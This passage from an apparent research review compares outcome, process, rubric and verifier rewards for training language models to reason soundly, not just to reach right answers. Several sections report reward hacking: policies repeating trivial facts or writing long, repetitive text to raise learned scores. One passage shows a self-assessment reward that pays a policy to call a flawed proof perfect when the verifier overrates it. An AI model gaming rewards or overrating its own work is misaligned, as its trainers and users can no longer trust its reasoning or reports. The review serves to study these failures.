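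The reward model also helped a model other than the one that produced its training data. The researchers used it to train a Llama 2 model with reinforcement learning, after that model had been fine-tuned on rationales from text-davinci-002, a much larger OpenAI model. The Llama 2 model then answered 2 more questions correctly on SingleEq, 7 more on AddSub and 7 more on MultiArith. All of these results concern final answers. Nobody graded the trained policies' rationales, so the experiment can't show whether the learned score made right answers more likely to rest on sound reasoning.

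### Why commonsense questions are different

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers alone, without rationales. This model reached 76.58% on CommonsenseQA and 65.21% on StrategyQA. Correctness-only reinforcement learning with rationales scored the same on StrategyQA and differed by 13 questions on CommonsenseQA. Training on the learned score did slightly worse than answer-only training on both sets. On MultiArith, however, the answer-only model reached only 11.67%, compared with 80.00% for the maximum rule.

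Training on rationales can lower accuracy. Llama 2 trained with the STaR method scored 63.63% on CommonsenseQA, about 13 points lower than when it was trained on answers alone. In the original STaR experiment with GPT-J, rationales had raised accuracy by almost nine points.

Unlike in arithmetic, blind guesses on commonsense questions are often correct, especially when the answer is yes or no, and this weakens the training signal for sound reasoning, as shown earlier. The learned reward model could in principle make up for this, but it was trained on labels that depend on the same answers.

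Commonsense reasoning also depends more on facts than on derivation. One StrategyQA question asks whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. A sound rationale is that the museum is in New York, thousands of miles away across an ocean, so the answer is no. If the rationale said Paris instead of New York, it would be false, but the answer would still be right and would still follow from it. A checker gives both rationales full reward, and so would a judge that tested only whether each step follows from the one before.

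A reader can find a mistake in arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but to find one here, the reader has to know where the museum is. A model that knows this may be able to answer the question without writing out any reasoning, which could be why training on answers alone did so well. If so, answer accuracy is a particularly poor guide to the quality of the rationale.

### Rewarding plausibility and consistency

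Some researchers have tried to reward the qualities of a good rationale directly. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, worked with T5-Large, a model of 0.7 billion parameters that was small even then. They first taught it to imitate GPT-3's rationales for questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly. Their method, MaRio, then used a correctness reward together with three scores for the rationale:

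- plausibility, a score from VERA, a model trained to judge whether commonsense statements are true;
- diversity, which falls when the rationale repeats the same sequences of two, three or four words;
- consistency, which measures how far the rationale helps another model reach the right answer.

The consistency score compares two models trained to answer the questions, one with the rationale and one without it:

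consistency = P(right answer | question, rationale) − P(right answer | question)

This score measures whether a rationale points to the right option, so a rationale can do well by stating the answer without giving a reason.

MaRio sorts the model's outputs into bands for each of these rewards, rather than adding the rewards together, and puts the matching band labels in front of the text during training. The model learns which kind of text goes with which labels, and at test time the researchers supply the labels for the top bands. The table compares MaRio with a version of STaR that repeatedly trains on the model's own right answers. For each set, the table uses whichever of MaRio's two variants had the better average, which slightly favors MaRio.

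| Question set | Accuracy, right-answer filter | Accuracy, MaRio | Plausibility, right-answer filter | Plausibility, MaRio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 61.57% | 65.07% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| QuaRel | 79.53% | 79.89% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.86% | 66.06% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| NumerSense | 51.76% | 55.28% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| QASC | 57.78% | 60.15% | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Judging by the percentages, MaRio answered one more question correctly on OpenBookQA, two more on QuaRel, seven more on NumerSense, 16 more on StrategyQA and 22 more on QASC. Its higher plausibility scores are expected, because it was trained on that score. Human raters provide more independent evidence. On OpenBookQA, where the two methods had almost the same accuracy and automatic scores, most raters preferred only MaRio's rationale for 69.65% of questions and only the filtered model's for 22.88%.

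Ramnath and colleagues conclude that training for accuracy doesn't naturally improve rationales. The OpenBookQA result supports the more limited claim that two models can be equally accurate while people clearly prefer one model's rationales. The raters' preference was weaker when they judged specific qualities. They found MaRio's rationale more plausible on about half the questions and the filtered model's more plausible on about a third. For consistency, the figures were 48% and 37%. Part of the overall preference may therefore come from style.

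The study also tested a stricter filter, which kept a right answer only if its rationale passed thresholds for plausibility, diversity and consistency. Accuracy was lower than with the right-answer filter on all five sets, and on OpenBookQA it fell from 65.86% to 56.63%. Plausibility also fell on two sets. A strict filter leaves fewer examples to learn from, and if the scores are unreliable, many of the discarded rationales were probably good. A gate that demotes right answers with low scores carries the same risk.

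Rewarding factual accuracy led to reward hacking in a separate experiment on StrategyQA. Ramnath and colleagues asked a larger language model whether each rationale was factually correct and used its probability of "yes" as the reward. When the question was whether a snow leopard can swim, the policy wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Adding a reward for diversity stopped the repetition, but the policy then left its rationales unfinished. For a question about hypothermia on Venus, it defined hypothermia but never mentioned Venus. These statements contain no errors but don't help answer the question, like the empty steps that earned high scores in mathematics.

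### Rewarding facts that help another model

Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) trained RAINIER to write a single useful fact instead of a full rationale. A separate question-answering model, UnifiedQA, then answers the question with that fact added to its input. Only RAINIER changes during training.

Let m be UnifiedQA's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one, so that a positive m means it answers correctly. The reward is

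r = ½ · [ tanh(m with the fact) − tanh(m without the fact) ]

Tanh flattens large values, so the reward depends mostly on whether the fact changes the answer. Raising m from −1 to +1 turns a wrong answer into a right one and gives a reward of 0.76, while raising it from +1 to +2 only makes a right answer more secure and gives 0.10. Because the formula uses the reference answer, it is closer to a correctness reward than to a judgment of the fact itself.

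The model, Rainier, had 0.77 billion parameters and was first trained to imitate facts written by a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. On five of the question sets used in training, its facts raised UnifiedQA's average validation accuracy from 55.07% to 60.36%, compared with 57.00% after imitation alone. On four new sets, accuracy rose from 39.59% to 41.53%, and more than half of that gain came from imitation. Using GPT-3's own facts gave slightly lower accuracy than Rainier's on the first five sets (59.54%) but higher accuracy on the new ones (45.00%).

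The facts also helped other question-answering models that had played no part in training, so Rainier hadn't simply learned the quirks of one model. But a fact could help a model reach the right answer without being true. Three experts judged a sample of the facts and found 64% correct and 25% incorrect, with the rest undetermined. In this sample, 420 facts turned a wrong answer into a right one and 246 did the opposite. The experts considered 84% of the 420 helpful. The other 67 or so corrected the answer without giving people a good reason for it.

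Those counts don't show how often Rainier's facts help in general. The experts judged at most 800 facts, and 666 of them had changed the answer, so the sample must have favored such cases.

### Using mathematical reward models in other subjects

Most of the process reward models described so far were trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also work in other subjects. The test used up to 150 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a vote among the solutions decided the answer. In the weighted version, each solution counted in proportion to the lowest score given to any of its steps.

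The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary vote and the change in percentage points when the votes are weighted by each of two models. One is *Math-Shepherd*'s model, trained on continuation labels, and the other is a Qwen model trained on the human labels of PRM800K.

| Subject | Ordinary vote | Change with *Math-Shepherd* | Change with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
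| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The Qwen model's gain is about seven questions out of 150 in mathematics and less than one question in history. Across all subjects except mathematics, it improved the vote by 0.71 points. Among these subjects, the gains were larger in physics and chemistry, probably because many of their questions need calculation. The model's score would be a poor reward in law or history because it does so little to distinguish good solutions from bad ones there.

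Zeng and colleagues then trained a reward model on solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, they report a gain of 7.9% over the ordinary vote, compared with 1.3% for a mathematical reward model from Qwen. This suggests that mathematical reward models are weak in other subjects at least partly because of their training data.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, produced the new step labels by looking for the first bad step in each of 84,098 solutions. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the labels that indicated no error and 70% of those that indicated one. They had given the model the correct answer and told it to treat any step that contradicted that answer as bad. When they removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the solutions labelled error-free fell from 83% to 7%.

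The test removed the answer and the definitions together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. But if the labeller relied heavily on the answer, its step labels would partly record whether each solution was right. It could then label a false statement as a good step because it led to the correct option, as with the museum in Paris.

### Outcome and process models across 14 subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same data to compare outcome and process reward models in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They built two versions of each, one that gives its score immediately and one that writes a critique first. The main test was best-of-N selection.

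In mathematics, the process model beat the outcome model, and the versions that wrote critiques beat those that didn't. Across the 14 subjects, the outcome and process models that didn't write critiques did about equally well. The outcome model that wrote critiques was the most reliable, while the process model that wrote them did badly. A revised version of the paper adds tests on graduate-level science, medicine and law, which show the same pattern.

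The training labels changed along with the subject, so they may also help explain the different results. Lee and colleagues say in an appendix that their outcome models for mathematics learned from PRM800K's human step labels, with a solution counted as right only if every step was right. In the other subjects, a solution counted as right if its final answer was, and the step labels were automatic. The outcome model therefore had an unusually good training signal in mathematics but still did worse than the process model, whose signal was much noisier in the other subjects.

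Lee and colleagues reversed some of the human step labels in mathematics to test the effect of noise. The process model that scored immediately was very sensitive to these errors, while the versions that wrote critiques were less so. Labels from a language model that is wrong about a quarter of the time could therefore explain much of the process model's lost advantage.

The critique-writing process model had a different problem: its training solutions differed in length from the test solutions. Its training data included a critique only if the verdicts on the steps matched the labels up to the first error. Critiques of long solutions often failed this check, so the filter removed many of them. It left 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the outcome model, and the remaining solutions had a noticeably different range of lengths from the test solutions. The process model did worst in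 the subjects where this mismatch was largest.

Long solutions may also be harder for process models to judge, because each extra step is another chance of a wrongly low score. Lee and colleagues prove that the error can grow with length. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a process model's score is at least

(σ² − 2γ) · T

where T is the number of steps, σ² is the least variance that each step adds, and γ limits how far the errors can cancel out. The corresponding bound for an outcome model doesn't grow with T. That contrast, however, depends on assuming that the variance of the outcome model's error stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is.

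The evidence from selection is mixed. Across the 14 subjects, the process model that wrote critiques tended to gain less over an ordinary vote when solutions were longer on average (correlation −0.61). The one that scored immediately showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). With 14 subjects, only the first correlation is clearly different from zero.

Lee and colleagues also argue that process models fail on solutions that recover from an early mistake. They tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions, or about 520. Process models did particularly badly at predicting that these answers were right. Judging by their number, these appear to be the same solutions used earlier to test whether a process reward model can detect flawed reasoning. A low score for one of them counts as a failure here,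 where the goal is to predict whether the answer is right, even though it would count as a success if the goal were to find the error.

Some of these solutions correct their mistake, but others, such as response E, reach the right answer by luck. A process model that stops at the first error unfairly penalizes the solutions that recover, while an outcome model that accepts all of these solutions also rewards the lucky ones.

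The outcome models used the reasoning to some extent, rather than just recognizing correct answers. Their predictions became much worse when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step.

These results are most useful for choosing among solutions when the answer is unknown. They come from a single run on multiple-choice questions, and none of the experiments used the scores to train a policy. An outcome model's success at selecting solutions is also a weak reason to add it to a correctness reward, since Gao and colleagues found that doing so made almost no difference.

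### Training with proof checks

One recent comparison of the rewards in training is the rubric experiment on science questions from the last section, which got its best result by combining the rubric with an answer check. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned score with a formal check. Its questions give a set of facts and rules, followed by a statement that the model must call true, false or unknown, so a blind guess is right a third of the time.

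The model writes three separate arguments: one that the statement is true, one that it is false, and one that the facts don't settle it. The arguments for true and false each include a proof for Lean to check. A reward for the final answer and the format applies to the whole response. Each argument also has its own reward, which depends on whether its conclusion is right, whether it agrees with the final answer and, where there is a proof, whether Lean accepts it. The advantage of a token inside an argument is

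advantage = A(response) + λ · A(argument)

where λ sets the weight of the argument's own reward. Suppose a response gives the right answer and has an advantage of +0.8, but its argument for "true" contains an invalid proof and has an advantage of −1.2. With λ at 0.5, the tokens in that argument get +0.2 while those outside the three arguments still get +0.8. With λ at 1, the flawed argument would get −0.4 and become less likely, although the answer was right. These numbers are invented, but they show how the method can separate a right answer from a bad argument within the same response.

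Chen and colleagues report average gains of 1.83% for Qwen3-8B, 6.39% for Qwen3-4B and 5.00% for Llama-3.1-8B over the strongest competing methods on six sets of logic questions. Not all of these gains come from the reward, because the model can also repair a rejected proof up to three times at test time using Lean's error messages.

Lean's verdict is much harder to exploit than a learned score, but it covers only part of the reasoning. An answer of "unknown" has no proof to check, so Lean can't detect when a model gives that answer correctly but for a bad reason. Lean also takes the facts and rules as given. It could confirm that a taxi from Tokyo can't reach a museum in Paris, but not that the museum is actually in New York.

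## What do the larger tests in mathematics show?

Most of the training experiments described so far checked final answers but not the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, made the first broad comparison that measured both. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. It reported final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains a mistake. To estimate trace error, annotators read 200 right-answer solutions from each trained model, with two people judging each solution.

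The two basic training methods were a right-answer filter like STaR's, starting from five worked examples, and fine-tuning on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. The filter needs only the final answer to each question, which is 1 to 4 tokens of labelling, while a written solution takes hundreds.

They also trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model, both of which gave a score after every step. The process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

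Both reward models could help choose an answer from 96 solutions at test time, and both could guide training. With the outcome reward model, the researchers trained the policy on the highest-scoring of 96 solutions to each problem. With the process reward model, they generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the highest-scoring one.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
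|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer filter | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then right-answer filter | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Right-answer filter | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
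| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model's score | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With voting, the filter and the human solutions gave almost the same final-answer error, but the filter's trace error was much higher. Uesato and colleagues conclude that labels for final answers are enough if only the answers matter. They found that a low trace error requires feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

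The headline result is a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and much larger model that answered from a few worked examples without further training. The fall therefore reflects a change of model as well as the effect of the supervision, so the comparisons within the table are more informative. The model that reached 3.4% learned from human-written solutions and an outcome reward model, without any human labels on its own steps.

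The trace errors are also uncertain because the two raters did not agree reliably. They gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

How rater disagreements are counted matters most for the claim that a learned score can replace feedback on the steps. Training on the outcome reward model's score instead of the right-answer filter reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. If a solution counts as flawed when at least one rater found a mistake, the error was 22.8% with the filter and 8.4% with the score. If both raters must have found a mistake, it was 2.1% with the filter and 2.6% with the score. All of the improvement therefore comes from solutions on which the raters disagreed. The advantage of human solutions over the filter is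 more robust because it appears under both counts.

One published example shows why raters might disagree. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he uses 6 a day. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12. The quoted statement is false, but some readers would treat it as a slip of wording.

Sounder reasoning also seemed to make it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the researchers let the system skip the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions, from 14.1% to 2.7%, but only threefold for the model trained with the filter. The researchers suggest that the reward model can rely more on the steps when right answers usually come from correct steps, though they didn't test this explanation.

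### How outcome labels can teach step judgments

The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77% of the time. Response C to the problem about Sam's dimes shows how this can happen. Its first step, 9 + 7 = 16, is correct, but its second, 16 / 2 = 7, is not. The outcome label is "wrong" after both steps, while the human label is "right" after the first and "wrong" after the second. A reward model given only the first step can't predict the error in the second, so it should predict success, which matches the human label and contradicts the outcome label.

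This can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared when Uesato and colleagues looked only at the last step of each solution. By then the answer is visible, and the two kinds of label differ only when a right answer rests on flawed reasoning. The reward model agreed more with the human labels overall, so it must have matched them in more than half of those cases. It gave low scores to solutions like B and E even though similar solutions had counted as successes in its training. The test set had only 162 solutions.

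The researchers suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a bad step than to work out the answer. Such a reward model has to judge a solution by its steps, and bad steps in GSM8K seldom lead to right answers. They warn that the result may not hold in other domains. It could also fail within mathematics if the reward model can work out the answers, or if flawed reasoning often leads to right answers, as it does on the olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench.

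Training on the outcome reward model's score also gave better answers than the right-answer filter, with or without a reward model at test time. Gao and colleagues later found almost no benefit from adding such a score to a correctness reward. One difference between the experiments that could matter is that the DeepMind researchers used the score to pick the best of 96 solutions, whereas the filter kept any that reached the right answer. They also ran only five rounds, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the score than a long run of reinforcement learning does.

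### Training on rubrics

Competition problems are a harder test, because flawed reasoning reaches the right answer on them more often. Mang and colleagues, who supplied the taxonomy of flaws, trained a second copy of their 4-billion-parameter model on a learned score based on rubrics instead of on correctness.

The researchers built the reward model in three stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with points for choosing a strategy, carrying out the calculations and connecting the results to the conclusion. The researchers told it to write criteria that would fit any valid method and catch the kinds of flaw in the taxonomy. They discarded problems on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer.

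Gemini then used the rubrics to score a mixture of its own solutions and the small model's. Finally, another copy of the small model learned to reproduce those scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

During the policy's training, this reward model's score, divided by ten, completely replaced the checker's reward. Training for the two policies was otherwise the same, with about 9,000 problems and 200 steps.

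The rubric scores identified flawed solutions with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small language model given the list of flaws and 0.38 for an existing process reward model. However, 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were flawed.

On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per question, Verified Pass@N, which requires Gemini to accept the reasoning, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Ordinary Pass@N also rose, from about 58% to 84%, so much of the verified gain came with more right answers. The exam has only 30 questions, so the verified gain is about 11 questions.

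### Did the grader favor the reward it helped to build?

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the solutions used to train the reward model, helped select the training problems and graded the results. If the policy had learned to write solutions that Gemini overrates, it could have scored higher on these tests without reasoning better. Mang and colleagues therefore compared Gemini's judgments with human ones for both policies.

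| | Trained on correctness | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to humans | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, according to humans | 152 | 153 |
| Flawed solutions that Gemini accepted | 8 | 1 |
| Sound solutions that Gemini rejected | 41 | 52 |

Gemini accepted fewer of the rubric-trained policy's flawed solutions and rejected a similar share of its sound ones, so it was not more lenient toward that policy. The human verdicts are good evidence against a large bias, though they are not completely independent because the annotators could consult language models.

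In the same counts, the improvement in reasoning looks much smaller than in the headline result. Rubric training added 53 sound solutions, but the number of right answers with flawed reasoning barely changed. Their share of all right answers fell from 38% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AIME result is so much larger partly because one success among many attempts is enough to count. If the chance of a sound solution to a hard question rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of finding at least one in 1,024 attempts rises from 19% to 87%. A rise in the rate of flawed solutions that Gemini accepts would be magnified in the same way. The human check used only four solutions per question from each policy, so it can't rule out such rare errors.

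Mang and colleagues also report that miracle steps, which are unexplained jumps to a correct result, fell 71%, from 175 to 50. This count relies on Gemini as the judge and excludes every solution to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. The researchers excluded these solutions because a rubric reward can't correct an error that the rubric misses. But among flawed solutions, training on rubrics most encourages those with perfect scores, so excluding them probably makes the fall look larger than it was.

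Other flaws fell less or became more common. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to longer, more detailed solutions. On the problem in which a point goes through the same three operations six times, the rubric-trained policy correctly proved that two rounds return the point to its start, then made an arithmetic slip in an unnecessary final check.

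Longer solutions could also be a form of reward hacking. The researchers reject this explanation because longer responses were less likely to pass verification (correlation −0.24), but that doesn't rule it out. Hard problems tend to produce both long responses and failures, so the correlation could be negative even if padding raised the score on any given problem.

The experiment also can't show that rewarding sound reasoning caused the gains. The rubric reward passes on information from Gemini, a far stronger model, as the researchers acknowledge. It also gives partial credit for wrong answers, and that kind of credit accounted for most of HERO's improvement in accuracy.

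### Matching the steps of a reference solution

In their 2026 comparison, Palandye and colleagues rewarded individual steps without using a learned reward model. A program compared the calculations in each response with those in GSM8K's written solution. The process reward was the proportion of steps that matched, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as that solution. Fluent prose doesn't affect the matching, but the program could penalize a valid solution that uses different calculations, such as 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 for Sam's dimes.

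They trained five Qwen2.5-0.5B models, one on this reward, one on correctness, and three on different weighted sums of the two. For three of these models, they judged whether the reasoning was valid on 45 questions.

| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy | Valid reasoning, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% | not reported |
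| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% | 10 |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. The abstract instead reports that this reward led to higher step validity and solution lengths closer to the reference than the correctness-only reward did. But in the results, the steps-only model's solutions differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the correctness-only model, and 64% of their steps matched, compared with 77%.

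The steps-only model often repeated calculations, or left the right one and later returned to it. A single contradiction can make such a solution invalid even if it contains a correct derivation of the answer. This may explain why accuracy and validity diverged so much. Adding a weight of just 0.1 on the answer was associated with shorter, more coherent solutions and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

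The difference between 10 and 27 valid solutions is too large to come from the choice of questions, but each reward had only one training run, so another run could change the order. The summed reward that gave the steps a weight of 0.1 did worse than correctness alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two signals, but with only one run, the cause could also be an unlucky start.

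### Doing without the checker

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, claim that a learned score can match a checker's reward. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), estimates for each step the probability hₜ that the solution goes wrong there, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. "Going wrong" means entering a state from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The estimated chance of success after T steps is

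S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

and the reward for step t is

rₜ = log(1 − hₜ)

The step rewards add up to log S, so the total depends on the estimated chance of a right answer. Each step's reward is at most zero, so extra steps can't raise the total, as with the Clip correction.

Suppose the model estimates h at 0.02 for the first step of response A and 0.03 for the second. The rewards are −0.02 and −0.03, and S is 0.95. If the model detects the mistake in C's second step and sets h to 0.90, that step gets −2.30 and S for C is about 0.10. C's first step, which is correct and the same as A's, still gets only −0.02.

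CRM would probably not penalize the rounding error in Response E. It treats every solution with a right answer as free of mistakes, so training pushes h toward zero at each step, including the one with the rounding error. For solutions with wrong answers, the reward model also learns where the first mistake occurs. Those locations come from the *Math-Shepherd* data, whose step labels depend on whether continuations reach the right answer. CRM needs no reference answers for the questions used in reinforcement learning, but its reward model has already learned from reference answers to other questions.

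The error locations were essential. In a selection test on MATH-500 with 128 solutions per problem, a CRM model trained without them picked a right answer 38.2% of the time, compared with 44.8% for a simple vote. Adding locations for a tenth of the wrong solutions raised the model's score to 47.6%, and adding them for all the wrong solutions raised it to 56.6%. This model learned much less about reasoning from outcome labels alone than DeepMind's had.

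Zhang and colleagues then used each reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Test | Checker | CRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Minerva Math | 38.6% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 39.3% | 42.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.6% | 23.3% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% |

CRM beat the checker on all six tests, but mostly by small margins. Its lead on AIME 2024 was four questions out of 30, and this shrank to one when the checker's reward was added. Such swings suggest a good deal of noise, and the table has no error bars. The results are stronger evidence that the two methods perform about equally well than that CRM is better.

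Two other learned rewards in the same experiment led to hacking, with scores rising quickly while the policies produced long, repetitive text and accuracy fell. The CRM run stayed stable. Its policy also used more phrases such as "let's check", which the researchers count as self-reflection, but they didn't test whether the policy was actually checking its work or whether its reasoning was sound. Given how the reward model learned, a policy could improve on all six tests while still writing solutions like E.

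### Rewards for proofs

A proof has no final answer to check against a reference, so the reward has to come from judging the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a verifier. Given a problem and a proof but no reference solution, the verifier lists any issues it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

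Mathematical experts scored an initial set of proofs. The verifier's reward was then

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

provided that its output had the right format. Like other judges rewarded only for their verdicts, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing an error that isn't there, and still earn the full reward.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also produced those ratings, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that it rates highly.

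The policy writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof. Its reward is

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the policy gives itself, and m is the rating of its assessment. Incorrectly formatted responses get nothing. With m at 1, the rewards work out as follows.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
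| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy earns more by admitting a flaw in its proof than by denying it, and much more still by writing a good proof. The incentive to admit flaws reverses when the verifier overrates a flawed proof. If the verifier scores that proof 1, a policy that claims the proof is perfect earns 1.00, while one that correctly scores it 0 earns at most 0.76.

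The verifier therefore has to improve as the policy improves. Shao and colleagues had it analyze each new proof many times and used a majority vote of meta-verifications to check every analysis that reported a problem. If the vote confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no valid problem was found, it received 1. They discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report good agreement with experts but give no figures.

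Repeated analysis helps when a flaw is hard to notice but can be detected. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding it, 64 independent analyses will almost certainly find it at least once. More analyses won't help if the verifier can't recognize that kind of flaw at all. This is a particular concern here because the policy starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier, so both may be unable to recognize the same flaws.

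Human experts graded the proofs for the main competition results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, above the best human score of 90. These runs used a lot of computation, as the model began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and when the model failed, it usually identified real faults in its own proof.

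The evidence for single attempts is weaker. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but the verifier that graded the proofs had also supplied DeepSeekMath-V2's training reward. None of these tests compares the model with a version trained on final answers alone, so they show that a learned reward can support rigorous proof writing, but not how much it helps.

### Where accuracy and soundness diverge

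The next table compares each reward with a correctness-only reward where the study allows it. For Uesato and colleagues and Mang and colleagues, soundness is the share of right answers whose reasoning human readers judged sound. For Palandye and colleagues, it is the share of all 45 solutions with valid reasoning. The accuracy figures for the rubric reward assume 660 solutions per policy, as the published counts imply. The accuracy figures for CRM are averages over its six tests.

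| Study | Model | Reward or training signal | Answer accuracy, from correctness-only | Soundness, from correctness-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B | Human-written solutions | 76.5% to 77.7% | 80.2% to 88.6% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B | Outcome reward model | 83.4% to 86.2% | 87.6% to 94.5% |
| Mang and colleagues | 4B | Rubric score | 61% to 69% | 62% to 67% |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | Matching steps only | 53.8% to 63.7% | 40% to 22% |
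| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | Matching steps (0.9), answer (0.1) | 53.8% to 61.1% | 40% to 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | CRM | 43.7% to 48.5% | not measured |
| Shao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base | Proof verifier | no final answers | no comparison |

Accuracy and validity diverge most clearly when the policy learns from matching steps alone, where accuracy rises by 10 points and validity falls by 18. In DeepMind's comparison of human-written solutions with the right-answer filter, accuracy differs by about one point and soundness by eight, so a test of final answers would have missed almost all of the effect.

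## Does rewarding the reasoning make it truer to how the model reached its answer?

The readers in those comparisons judged whether a solution's steps were valid, not whether the model used them to reach its answer. Suppose a model recalls that the answer to the problem about Sam's dimes is 8, and then writes response A (9 + 7 = 16, and 16 / 2 = 8). Every step is valid, but the model got the 8 from memory. Response E uses a faulty rounding method, but if the model did round both halves to 4, the response accurately describes how it reached 8.

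Reasoning can also be valid, and be what the model used, without letting a reader recover the answer. For example, "Add the two lots of dimes and halve the total" is a valid method that the model may well have followed, but someone who hasn't seen the question can't get 8 from it. A correctness-only reward doesn't require valid steps, a recoverable answer or steps that the model used. Most learned scores target only the validity of the steps, and they can overrate the validity of fluent text.

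### Measuring whether the steps matter

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes one measure of whether the model used its reasoning and another of whether a reader could recover the answer from it.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after each token k and make the model answer immediately. They record the probability pₖ that it gives to the answer it reached with the full chain of T tokens, and compare this with the probability p_T after the full chain:

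CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

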